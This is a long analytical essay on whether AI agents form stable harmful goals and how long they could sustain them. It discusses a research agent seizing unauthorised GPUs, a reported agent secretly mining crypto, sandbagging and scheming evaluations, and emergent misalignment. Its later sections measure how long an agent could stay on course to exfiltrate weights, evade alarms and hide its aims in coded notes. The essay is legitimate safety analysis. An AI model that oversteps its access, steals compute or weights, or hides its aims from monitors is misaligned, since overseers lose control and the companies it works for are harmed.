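The fullest argument about planning skill is in *Context-dependent consequentialism*, where Matt debates the researcher Jeremy Gillen. Both discuss the AI that carries a machine-learning project through six months. Suppose that partway through, it needs more graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most AI training), and a server it has no permission to use has some. In Gillen's account, the agent looks for computing power, finds the server, and tries one way in after another: searching everything it can read for passwords, asking staff for access, tricking them into giving it, or exploiting a program it is allowed to run. If all of these fail, it looks for processors elsewhere or for a way to do without them. Matt and Gillen are more interested in whether a capable research AI would do this than in whether it could.

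Gillen first took Matt to be describing a planner with a built-in rule against methods like seizing processors. He thought such an agent could exist and remain stable, but that getting the rule into an AI would be about as hard as getting the right goal into it. Matt meant an agent that has no such rule because the idea never comes up. An AI that learns by imitating people picks up humanlike tactics and gets good at combining them. If seizing processors isn't among those tactics, the agent doesn't propose it. On this view, a system can know about a tactic without considering it when it plans, and the same system might choose chess moves by searching ahead but tell jokes by repeating ones it has heard.

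Gillen answered that researchers constantly discover they lack something, work out where to get it, and get it. He argued that an AI that produces new results must have learned this routine from thousands of variants and must be able to apply it to obstacles nobody has overcome before. It would handle a shortage of GPUs the same way. Gillen claimed he could find more than ten parts of any truly novel six-month project that are further from the training data than the route to more GPUs, and he called this his crux. Matt said he had no refutation and would need to think about it.

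That would be the best argument in the exchange if "further from the training data" were clearer, but Gillen admitted that he had no good definition of it.

The distance that matters is how far apart two things are for the training process, which can differ a good deal from how far apart they seem to a person. Matt's example was a language model that can name Tom Cruise's mother but, given her name, can't name her son. Gillen replied that a particular fact may be hard for the agent to retrieve, but the procedure for finding it is always available. His prediction also covers only problems that nobody has specifically trained the agent to leave alone. Developers penalise theft but have no reason to penalise an unusual proof technique, so an agent might try very unusual proof techniques and still stop short of theft.

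This stemmed from a disagreement about how learning systems improve. Matt thought they do so mostly by storing more ready-made judgement. A chess program with excellent learned evaluations of positions may search the same way as one with a few crude hand-written rules, yet it plays like a much more purposeful opponent. He thought good habits could add up to good planning in the domain where the system learned them, without a general planner. Gillen thought stored habits help least with new obstacles, and that most obstacles in research are new. He would call anything that reliably gets round new obstacles a planner, however messy its internal workings, and he expected the first dangerous AIs to be very messy.

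Two real incidents bear on the example. In the first, a research team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba caught an agent called ROME trying to mine cryptocurrency during its own training, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026). The agent opened a hidden connection from a cloud machine to an outside address and diverted GPUs to the mining. No prompt requested this and the task didn't require it, according to the team's paper, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining*. That counts against Matt's hope that an agent will keep to the methods of its assigned work. But it also fits Gillen's account badly, because ROME took processors away from the work instead of finding more for it. Tom's Hardware reports that the team called the behaviour "instrumental side effects"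 of tool use under reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outcomes, but that label doesn't specify what goal the mining served.

The Mythos 5 run, in which each missing item led the model to search for the next, is closer to Gillen's route. But the model had been assigned to hack, so it didn't have to take the idea of breaking in from another kind of work. Neither case shows a research agent stealing processors to finish its research, but they make it unwise to assume that such an agent would never think of it. If the agent doesn't steal them, it is more likely that training made it reluctant than that the idea never occurred to it.

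### Tendencies that stay behind a cue

Some evidence on whether a bad tendency spreads to other contexts comes from fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. Researchers found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code without telling the user also began praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This is called emergent misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later tested three proposed remedies in *Conditional misalignment* and found that each could confine the problem to certain contexts without removing it.

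Mixing good examples in with the bad ones is one remedy, but it can leave a model misaligned on prompts that resemble the bad examples. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes containing a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer when asked how to make a quick buck, but did 4.3% of the time when asked how to make one in the maritime industry. It also gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but gave them 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip.

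A second experiment trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversation. In every mixture up to 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When the instructions told it to format its answers as Python code, a version trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. For GPT-4.1 the corresponding figures were under 2.1% and 31.2%. The second remedy, training on good conversations after the insecure code, had a similar result. Even after 10,000 examples, some misaligned answers still appeared when the prompt contained the coding cue.

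A tendency can stay tied to a context through a fair amount of further training, which is some evidence against the view that a model will settle into a single character. The boundary of the context is odd, however, because a question about what the model would wish for is not a programming task, whatever format the answer takes. The third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds a statement to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour acceptable. After this training, instructions of a similar form could trigger misalignment even if they had the opposite meaning, and when the cue was present, the misconduct was worse than anything in the training examples. All of these findings come from answers to short questions, and none of the models had to carry out a plan or had months to examine its own conduct.

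### What reflection would change

Gillen's other main claim was that goals tied to a context are unstable under reflection. The dialogue's best illustration is an AI trained to favour the research style of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Matt expected the training to lastingly narrow the AI's range of ideas without altering its goal. Gillen pointed out that after six months of reading other people's research, the AI might notice that it rarely had certain kinds of ideas. It would treat this as an obstacle and practise having them. If the style had become part of its goal, the AI might keep it even after noticing that it limited its ideas. But if an AI left other people's servers alone merely out of habit, it could train itself out of that habit too.

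Gillen and Matt stopped before debating reflection properly, but Gillen guessed Matt would reply that an intelligence that doesn't reflect much is reasonably simple to build. On this view, developers could train an agent on examples of not reflecting, even where reflection would be obvious and useful, and lose only a little capability. A commenter on *Context-dependent consequentialism* made the related suggestion that there may be a sweet spot in which an agent plans well enough to be useful but doesn't look for conflicts among its values. Humans can apparently be like this, and the commenter gave the example of an accountant who works for the Nazis for forty years and thinks only about accounting.

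The response was that hard problems force an agent to fail and rethink its strategy, so useful agents will reflect. The commenter then fell back on a narrower proposal, that the agent may rethink its methods but never reflect above a certain level. That seems possible, but the block would make a very hard problem even harder to solve, and it would have to survive six months of work on that problem while the agent's own competence worked against it.

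This is a serious worry about methods, but a much weaker argument that goals will spread between contexts. Through reflection, an agent removes what it sees as a hindrance to its current goal, and a different goal in another session usually isn't a hindrance. The research agent has a reason to get over its reluctance to use the server, but no obvious reason to make the same model secretly care about machine learning when somebody next starts it to translate a manual.

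### Pressure towards consistency

According to an older argument, minds tend towards global coherence whether or not anyone intends it. Katja Grace defended a version of this argument in an AI Impacts essay on coherence. Inconsistent preferences lead an agent to waste things it values, which creates an incentive to remove the inconsistency. The agent can reform itself, the people or training processes that produce it can make it more consistent, or more consistent agents can outcompete it.

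Grace describes an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a worse membership than the original $5 one. If the program wants the user to have both money and a good membership, and merely weighs them differently each time, it is defeating its own preferences and has a reason to change, though someone could always insist that it wanted exactly this sequence of purchases.

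An agent with inconsistent preferences might not reform itself. Take someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Starting with mushroom, this person pays a penny to switch to pineapple, swaps that for onion, then swaps the onion for mushroom, ending up with the original pizza and a penny less. An outsider would call this wasteful, but the person saw every trade as an improvement, and it isn't clear why the lost penny should count for more than the three improvements. People do tend to revise such preferences when they notice them, but that isn't enough to show that unfamiliar minds would.

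More importantly for context-bound goals, Grace concedes that a creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and at ten on every other day faces no obvious internal pressure to change. Its preferences depend on the day, but they aren't inconsistent. The same is true of an AI that wants research results in research sessions and accurate translations in translation sessions.

Pressure towards consistency might still come from outside the AI. If the owner of the ball-buying AI wouldn't pay $13 for a red ball, and the AI pays $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of them together have done worse than they could have. The owner then has a reason to fix the AI, but would fix it to match their own preferences. This commercial pressure pushes a model towards serving its users consistently, and produces a harmful global goal only if the training goes wrong. Grace also says that nobody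 knows how strong these forces are, and humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years.

### Some goal in each session, or one goal in all of them

*Two Tales of AI Takeover* examines what the standard stories of catastrophe need. In one story, a model behaves well during training because it is waiting for a chance to pursue a hidden long-term goal. In the other, it learns to value reward and seizes control to secure more of it. The essay finds the same two assumptions in both:

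- The Preference Assumption: by default, training gives an AI preferences about outcomes that extend beyond the current session and stay much the same from one session to the next.
- The Planning Assumption: by default, the AI chooses its actions by planning for the outcomes that those preferences rank highest.

*Two Tales* grants that developers are building AIs that pursue goals and get round obstacles. Gillen and a co-author, Barnett, had argued that powerful systems will act to produce specific outcomes, but the essay objects that this shows at best that an AI pursues some outcome in each session, while the stories need it to pursue the same outcome in every session. Gillen and Barnett themselves saw little initial reason for a trained AI to have completely stable goals, and according to the essay, they give no clear account of how stability would arise later.

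Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known proponents of the older picture, has a reply of sorts, which is that if a system reliably produces good work in all kinds of sessions, something fixed must be selecting that work. *Two Tales* agrees, but suggests that the fixed thing could be a standard such as "do the requested task in an acceptable way". A model following this standard might have the goal of getting a user to a meeting next Thursday in one session, and of answering a scientific question in another. The first goal extends well past the end of the session, but it came from the user's request and needn't appear in any other session.

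The essay argues that a model would not necessarily try to make its current goal permanent. Protecting the goal would help achieve it, but the agent's other values also count, as in Thorstad's argument about robbing a bank. An agent that adopted a goal only because a user asked for help may not want to keep it afterwards.

Some writers go further and treat context-bound goals as the normal case. They replace the usual utility function U(s), which gives each outcome s a score, with U(s, c), in which the score also depends on the context c. A fixed goal is then the special case in which c makes no difference. Such cases are rare among the possibilities. Three outcomes, for example, can be ranked in six ways. Across ten contexts, that gives 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, combinations of rankings, and only six have the same ranking in every context.

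This count proves little, because training doesn't draw a combination at random. *Two Tales* makes the same objection to the counting arguments on the other side, borrowing a parody from the researcher Quintin Pope. There are very many ways for an image generator to draw a secret llama and erase it before drawing what the user wanted, but nobody concludes from this that image generators are likely to do so.

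A better argument from the same camp compares two agents that have both learned to travel from A to D by way of B and C. One wants D from the start. The other wants B when it is at A, C when it is at B, and D when it is at C. They behave identically in training, so rewards can't separate them. Blocking the road between B and C would separate them, because only the agent that wants D has a reason to skip C. Tasks full of new obstacles therefore favour agents that keep a distant aim, as Gillen would expect. But the agent only needs to keep that aim until the task is done, so these tasks don't favour agents that still want D during the next one.

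An AI whose goal is tied to one context can still be dangerous. A commenter on *Two Tales* imagined an instance that becomes a paperclip maximiser because of a typing error in an otherwise innocuous page of instructions. It hacks some computers and gives copies of itself the same page, so the copies share its goal even though the goal never carries over to other contexts.

### Tests for preferences that outlast the session

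Experiments can help show whether current models have preferences about what happens after a session ends. Suppose a model sitting a maths test learns that a high score will lead its developer to retrain it afterwards. If it deliberately scores badly, it has given up a good score now for a later effect. That result alone wouldn't establish such a preference, because the model might have misunderstood the test or taken the warning as a hint about what the tester wanted. A researcher has to remove the basis for each alternative explanation in turn and check whether the behaviour persists, a procedure called ablation.

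Apollo Research's 2024 paper on in-context scheming includes ablations of this kind for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a 2025 paper on anti-scheming training includes them for OpenAI's o3. One of the researchers has argued that instruction-following and confusion don't explain the results, and that any adequate explanation must include preferences that extend beyond the session. The researcher also mentioned other runs in which models gave up reward within the session.

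But ordinary use offers some evidence that goals stay in their context. A model that liked completing tasks would try to get more of them, for example by steering users towards giving it extra work. Models seldom do this. They mostly try to carry out the instruction they are given and show little concern for anything outside it, though people who make this point allow for exceptions such as Claude 3 Opus.

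These findings can both be right, since a preference can be real but too weak to show up in daily work. Even if every result held, though, the ablations could show only whether a preference reaches beyond the session. A preference can do that and still belong to one context, as the user's meeting next Thursday shows. Showing global coherence would require finding the same preference in many unrelated contexts.

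*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026), a more recent benchmark, suggests that such aims come mainly from context. Covert misbehaviour rose sharply when the prompt gave an agent a long-term goal, though it didn't disappear without one. The models tested were not the newest, and the benchmark kept only scenarios in which at least one model had schemed, so its rates don't show how often models scheme in ordinary use.

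### Coherent runs of an incoherent model

Doubts about the link between capability and coherence often draw on human examples. People who want to be more capable earn money, befriend the powerful or take courses, which leaves less time to become more coherent by thinking about what they have really wanted. Children and language models also acquire a tangle of habits long before they can examine any of them. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* argues that no human or animal is strongly coherent, and that deep learning seems unlikely to produce a system that is.

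One reply is that this is the wrong sort of coherence to worry about, because an agent must avoid undermining its own efforts to be dangerous but doesn't need self-knowledge. Effective people generally avoid undermining their own efforts when they are pursuing something well defined, like money.

A second reply is more useful because it ties the need for coherence to tasks rather than to minds. Anything that completes a long and complicated task has to keep directing its actions toward that task. Someone multiplying two ten-digit numbers by hand is extremely coherent for twenty minutes, but may be disorganized for the rest of the week. Similarly, a model's weights could contain many inconsistent habits while a particular run of the model pursues one result throughout. This is very close to the distinction between local and global coherence. Some people who doubted that capable AIs would become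 coherent found this reply more plausible than the claim they had been attacking.

Defenders of the older picture think a system's conflicting goals would eventually combine into one. In one illustration, two ferrets operate a person like a robot. One wants bagels and the other wants to argue on an internet forum. The forum ferret drops a box of a hundred bagels to argue for five minutes, and the bagel ferret sells the phone for the price of three bagels. Both would get more by striking a bargain, and the person would then behave as though they had one goal. A sceptic can answer that training data and surroundings shape a mind far more than bargains among its parts do. In language models, an aim that exists only in the payroll session is also never active alongside one that exists only in the forecasting session, so there is no opportunity to trade one off against the other. That would change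 if developers built models that keep learning while in use, or if aims began to carry over between sessions.

If a model is coherent within runs rather than across them, an investigator who searches the weights for a single fixed goal, or averages behaviour over thousands of short prompts, could find no consistent goal and wrongly conclude that the model is harmless. The research agent would be worth testing in the state it reaches after weeks of failed experiments, when it is short of processors and can access the server. A tester would have to recreate that history along with the question. The experiments with fish and Python strings suggest varying the format of the instructions too, since a cue may be unrelated to the task's subject.

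A model with the same goal in every session would also have to hide it in every session from anyone who asked. This would take a lot of coherence, and at least one researcher who trains models to keep secrets expects questioners to extract the secrets fairly easily, even as models become smarter. A goal that arises only in the fourth month of a research project wouldn't need to be hidden in other sessions. If someone asked the model in a fresh session whether it would steal processors, it could say no, and that would be true of that session.

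## How long and how reliably an agent must stay on course

An agent with a harmful aim that exists only in one session must keep that aim until it has finished acting on it, and must be capable enough to finish. The third premise of the local-coherence argument, that a capable agent can hold an aim for long enough, assumes both. Whether an agent can do this depends on how long the sequence of actions is, how often the agent makes mistakes, and how many of them it can correct.

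### The arithmetic of a long attempt

Suppose an agent must complete a sequence of n steps, gets each one right independently with probability p, and fails if it gets any step wrong. Its chance of finishing is then pⁿ. An agent that is 99% reliable per step completes 200 steps with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. To have an even chance, it would need to be about 99.65% reliable per step.

Real agents notice and fix some of their mistakes, as when one mistypes a file name, gets an error message and tries again. If an agent slips on one step in a hundred but repairs nine slips in ten, only one step in a thousand does lasting damage, and its chance of completing all 200 steps rises to 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. Over 50 steps, the same agent would finish about 61% of the time without repairs and 95% of the time with them. The argument that long plans must fail because small error rates multiply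 therefore works only if most errors are permanent.

Steps are awkward to count, because one person can describe as ten steps what another describes as a thousand. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured tasks by the time a human would need for them instead. He borrowed a model from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. Its central quantity is the hazard, the chance that something fails in the next moment given that it has survived so far. If the hazard is constant, the chance of success is

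S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where t is the time the task would take a human and h is the length of task that the agent completes half the time, known as its 50% time horizon. The horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a horizon of ten hours completes a 20-hour task 25% of the time and a 40-hour task about 6% of the time. It is 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about nine minutes.

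Ord fitted this model to data from the research organisation METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), where Thomas Kwa and colleagues (2025) had tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Given that 50% horizon, a constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and the difference is within the noise. Ord's curve fitted about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two. He took this as indirect evidence that a long task is a chain of smaller ones that must all succeed, and that the agents of early 2025 were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

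Human success rates in the same data did not fit a constant hazard. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard predicts a success rate of about 6% at twelve hours, but the actual rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at going back to fix a failed part. He also noted that the difference could arise because the graph pooled people of different ability.

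### Whether the hazard falls during a task

A constant hazard means that an agent's past work makes no difference to its chance of failing next. That is hard to believe of an agent that checks its work, since by the tenth hour it may have learned how the code is organised and which tools work. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant-hazard hypothesis. An analysis by Gus Hamilton had persuaded him. Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which one can write as

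S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, the hazard is constant, as in Ord's original model. When k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model and clustered around 0.6, while the estimate for humans was about 0.37. The agents' k barely changed over the years. Newer models had longer horizons because their hazard was lower throughout the task.

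METR's log-logistic curve has a similar shape in the middle but different tails. The table compares the three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours. The log-logistic row assumes that the agent's 80% horizon is a quarter as long as its 50% horizon, as it is for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3.2 hours | 9 minutes | 6% |
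| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 1.5 hours | 31 seconds | 20% |
| Log-logistic | 2.5 hours | 6 minutes | 20% |

Long attempts look more feasible under the two later curves than under the first, but near-certain success looks less feasible. Ord found that the Weibull put the 99% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time, at a twentieth of the log-logistic's estimate, and the data gave no basis for choosing between them. The feasibility of a dangerous sequence therefore depends heavily on whether the agent can fail four times in five or must not fail at all.

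Even the claim that the hazard falls may be wrong. Suppose an agent has a half-life of two hours on half of all tasks and fifty hours on the other half. It then succeeds on about 60% of four-hour tasks. A single constant hazard would give 36% at eight hours, but the average is 48%, because the agent still completes most of the easier tasks. The hazard seems to fall although it is constant within every task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that, in a standard model of tasks of varying difficulty, no log-logistic or Weibull curve of success against task length can rule out a hazard that rises within each task.

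Running the same task twice helps test whether the hazard changes during a task. If the hazard is constant, the chance that both runs succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long and otherwise equally hard. If the hazard rises during the task, both runs succeeding is more likely than one success on the longer task. Zhao applied this test to METR's public data and found no model whose 95% interval clearly indicated a falling hazard. For the five frontier models in METR's older data release, every interval from runs in separate batches indicated a rising hazard. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

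Zhao cautions that the test assumes, among other things, that a long task behaves like a short one that goes on for longer, and METR never observed the same task at two lengths. The results could also mean that how long a task takes humans is a loose measure of its difficulty, so that an agent always solves some two-hour tasks and never solves others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* provides some support for this second explanation. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

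A 50% horizon is a poor guide to whether an agent can complete a particular sequence of that length, since the agent might succeed nearly every time or never. To find out whether a coding agent could copy its weights out of a particular company, a tester would do better to set up that task with dummy weights and have the agent attempt it many times.

### The time-horizon measurements

To measure an agent's horizon, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For some tasks it estimates the time instead. It then runs the agent six times on each task, checks the runs for cheating, and fits a curve of success against the logarithm of human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. It measures the difficulty of the work rather than how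 long an agent can run unattended. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The first four rows below come from that release, and METR has since corrected a mistake that affected its figures. The last row is the estimate reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

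| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1 hour 41 minutes | 58 minutes to 2 hours 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The intervals widen because METR was running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a human eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so the suite gave little basis for an upper bound on its estimate. Lee reports that METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that the suite could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

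METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. The full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the updated suite contains much longer tasks and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish work that takes a human about a working week. The length of tasks that leading models can complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The longer tasks should make the working-week estimate more reliable than the one for Opus 4.6, but it would be rash to assume it is accurate to within a factor of two.

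One reason for that caution is uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for this uncertainty. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less stable. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Including humans' failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

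The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans about 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though each is a tenfold increase.

Horizons shrink considerably when the required reliability goes up. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% reliability and 25 minutes for 80%. The first is more than five times the second, whereas a constant hazard rate predicts a ratio of about three. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at four hours.

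The 80% figures aren't separate measurements, however. As METR (2026) explains, its curve has only two parameters, so it cannot fit the top and the bottom separately. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the whole curve flattens, and its 80% horizon can go down even though it does no worse on short tasks. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

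If the hazard is constant, the 99% horizon reaches a given length about six doublings after the 50% horizon does. That delay is between three and four years at the seven-month doubling time Ord used, and less than two years at the current doubling time of 3.6 months. If the Weibull curve is right, the delay is about ten doublings, or three years at the current pace.

### Three ways for a dangerous sequence to fail

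These models all group failures together, but an agent with a harmful aim can fail in at least three ways. The hypothetical coding agent that tries to copy its weights during a storage repair might lack the skill to get past the company's encryption. It might lose the goal by becoming so absorbed in the repair that it never returns to the copying. Or it might copy everything successfully but carelessly run a command that sets off an alarm and exposes it.

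METR's measurements don't separate the first two, since a run counts as a failure whether the agent couldn't do the work or lost track of what it was doing. They barely measure the third, because nobody in the tests is trying to stop the agent.

If each kind of failure has its own constant hazard and they strike independently, the hazards add up:

1/h = 1/h_skill + 1/h_goal + 1/h_exposure

Suppose the agent has an even chance of failing from lack of skill within 40 hours, of losing its goal within 40 hours, and of being exposed within 10 hours. Its combined half-life is then about 6.7 hours. Doubling the skill figure to 80 hours raises the combined half-life only to 7.3 hours, while doubling the exposure figure to 20 hours raises it to 10. With these invented numbers, good monitoring protects a company more than the limits of the agent's skill do, and danger would rise less than METR's horizons.

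The independence assumption likely understates the risk to the company, though. A more skilful agent would probably also be better at avoiding alarms, and one that knew the company's systems well enough to move the weights might know what triggers them.

### Mistakes that an agent cannot take back

The original METR paper listed ways in which its tasks differ from real work, and Witkin quotes several of them in *Against the METR graph*. A computer can score every task. No task involves other autonomous agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few punish mistakes. Each of these differences makes a benchmark task easier than a series of actions that must stay hidden or that others are resisting. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about how soon AI could replace large numbers of workers or threaten humanity. That goes too far, since an agent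 that can't debug a program for ten hours is unlikely to manage a ten-hour break-in.

The lack of punishment is probably the most important. Repair raised the chance of completing 200 steps from 13% to 82%, but an agent can't repair an alert that has already reached a security team. Suppose a slip on any of 20 of the 200 steps ends the attempt, while the agent still repairs nine in ten slips on the rest. Its chance of success falls from 82% to 68%. If a slip on any of 100 steps ends the attempt, it falls to 33%.

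An agent must also notice a mistake before it can repair it. A failed command usually produces an error message, but the agent usually sees no sign that a command has aroused suspicion. It may carry on for an hour after a reviewer has decided to shut it down. On a benchmark, it can often run the tests to check its progress. People and other agents also matter because they react. An engineer might change a password or ask the agent what it is doing, and the agent must then change its plan.

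Some differences from METR's tasks make a dangerous sequence easier than its length suggests. METR counts only work that nobody could easily divide into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Splitting a large transfer into pieces too small to trigger an alarm is mostly this kind of repetition. It could take days without requiring a long time horizon, although each piece adds a chance of discovery. METR also keeps its tasks self-contained, so the people it times know little about the project beforehand. An agent that has spent a week repairing a storage system, however, may already know where the weights are and who checks the logs.

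Speed also helps the agent. If a company reviews its logs every evening, elapsed time matters, and an agent that works several times faster than a person could complete a sequence that would take a person 40 hours in a day or so. Unlike an agent in a benchmark, it doesn't have to finish. It could prepare, find that conditions were bad, and go back to the repair without having done anything obviously wrong.

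### Keeping a goal over a long session

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal during a long session. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, tested for it by giving agents a goal in their instructions and then pressuring them towards a different one. In some runs, the competing goal came from the environment. In others, the agent first had to pursue a second goal as a means to the original, and the researchers tested whether it would return to the original. They compared the agent's behaviour with a neutral baseline. Drift could show up, for example, in the profits from its choices.

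All the agents drifted to some extent. They drifted more when they had to adapt over a long period and when someone was pushing them off course. The amount of drift differed greatly between more and less capable agents. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. A token is a word or part of a word, so this is about as much text as a novel.

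Further tests pointed to pattern-matching as a cause. The deeper an agent was into its context, the more readily it continued whatever pattern it found there. This makes sense for a program that works by continuing text. If the instructions say to pursue one goal but the last fifty actions all served another, those actions are strong evidence of what comes next, so the agent can drift without anyone persuading it to. *Inherited Goal Drift* (March 2026), a successor built on the same code, argues in its subtitle that contextual pressure can undermine agents' goals.

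Drift through pattern-matching could either ease or add to worries about purposeful harm. It could end a dangerous sequence early, because the ordinary work surrounding the harmful steps may lead the agent to return to that work. It could also prolong a dangerous sequence. An agent that has spent three hours collecting passwords for a legitimate reason has a context full of password collecting, and it might continue after the reason no longer applies.

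These experiments also tested a goal that the instructions stated openly, so it stayed in the context where the agent could refer back to it. A harmful aim that arises midway through a session has no such reminder unless it follows from the assigned task, as it did for the agents in the earlier incidents. Long sessions make this harder, because an agent whose context fills up has to work from summaries or notes. If it leaves a secret aim out of them, it may forget the aim, but writing it down lets a monitor read it. Vague or coded notes might hide the aim, but the agent would have to interpret them correctly later. This trade-off offers protection mostly when a sequence is too long for a single context. It does little against a theft that takes an hour, and it weakens if the aim comes from the weights, since the agent may then form it again without any notes.

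*Inherited Goal Drift* cites a 2025 simulation by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson in which agents ran a vending-machine business. Even capable models could fail catastrophically over runs of more than 20 million tokens, more than 200 times the earlier record of 100,000. These failures don't by themselves show goal drift, because an agent can bankrupt a business while still trying to make money.

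Newer agents have stayed on course for longer in less controlled conditions. In its hours-long security exercise, Claude Mythos 5 returned to publishing its software package after its detours. It was pursuing an assigned goal and had no need to hide, so the run is better evidence about skill and persistence than about secrecy.

### From tens of minutes to a working week

When Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it judged the model unreliable beyond tens of minutes of autonomous work. This was reasonable, since Opus 4 had an 80% horizon of about 20 minutes on METR's tasks, according to tdo. A model that loses track of its task within an hour can't carry out a long plan, whatever its goals, so this limitation was a reason to think Opus 4 was safe.

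That argument no longer holds on the benchmark. METR later estimated a 50% horizon of 1 hour 41 minutes for Opus 4, at which the constant-hazard model predicts that it would complete a half-hour task about 81% of the time. For a model with a 40-hour horizon, the constant-hazard model predicts 99% and the Weibull curve predicts 95%. A model like GPT-6 Astra would routinely complete a half-hour sequence that Opus 4 could not complete reliably, provided that the sequence resembles METR's tasks.

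Company data suggests that real work is harder. Naam compared METR's figures with data that Google and OpenAI published about their own staff's use of agents. On real research tasks, the 80% horizon was about nine minutes at Google and about 16 at OpenAI, after Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. Extrapolating METR's trend gives horizons 33 to 41 times longer. Part of the gap arises because METR times contractors, and an expert who knows the project may finish the same task up to ten times faster. The rest is probably because real work is messier. By this measure, the 2025 description of Opus 4 still fits current agents fairly well.

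An agent can fall below 80% reliability on tasks that take a person a quarter of an hour and still finish a third of those that take most of a working day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks needing two to four hours of human work, and from 13% to 35% on tasks needing four to eight. Success falls slowly as tasks get longer. If the rate is 46% at three hours, a constant chance of failure per hour would give 21% at six, well below OpenAI's estimate of 35%.

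A one-in-three success rate is a nuisance for a company that wants finished code, but it would be alarming for one guarding its weights. How alarming depends on how many attempts an agent gets and how many are caught. OpenAI's average also covers large differences between kinds of work. Its agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Those systems hold copies of the weights, so an agent trying to steal the weights might have to work on the software it handles worst. That lack of skill gives some protection for now, but OpenAI is presumably trying to fix it.

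## What differences between repeated runs show

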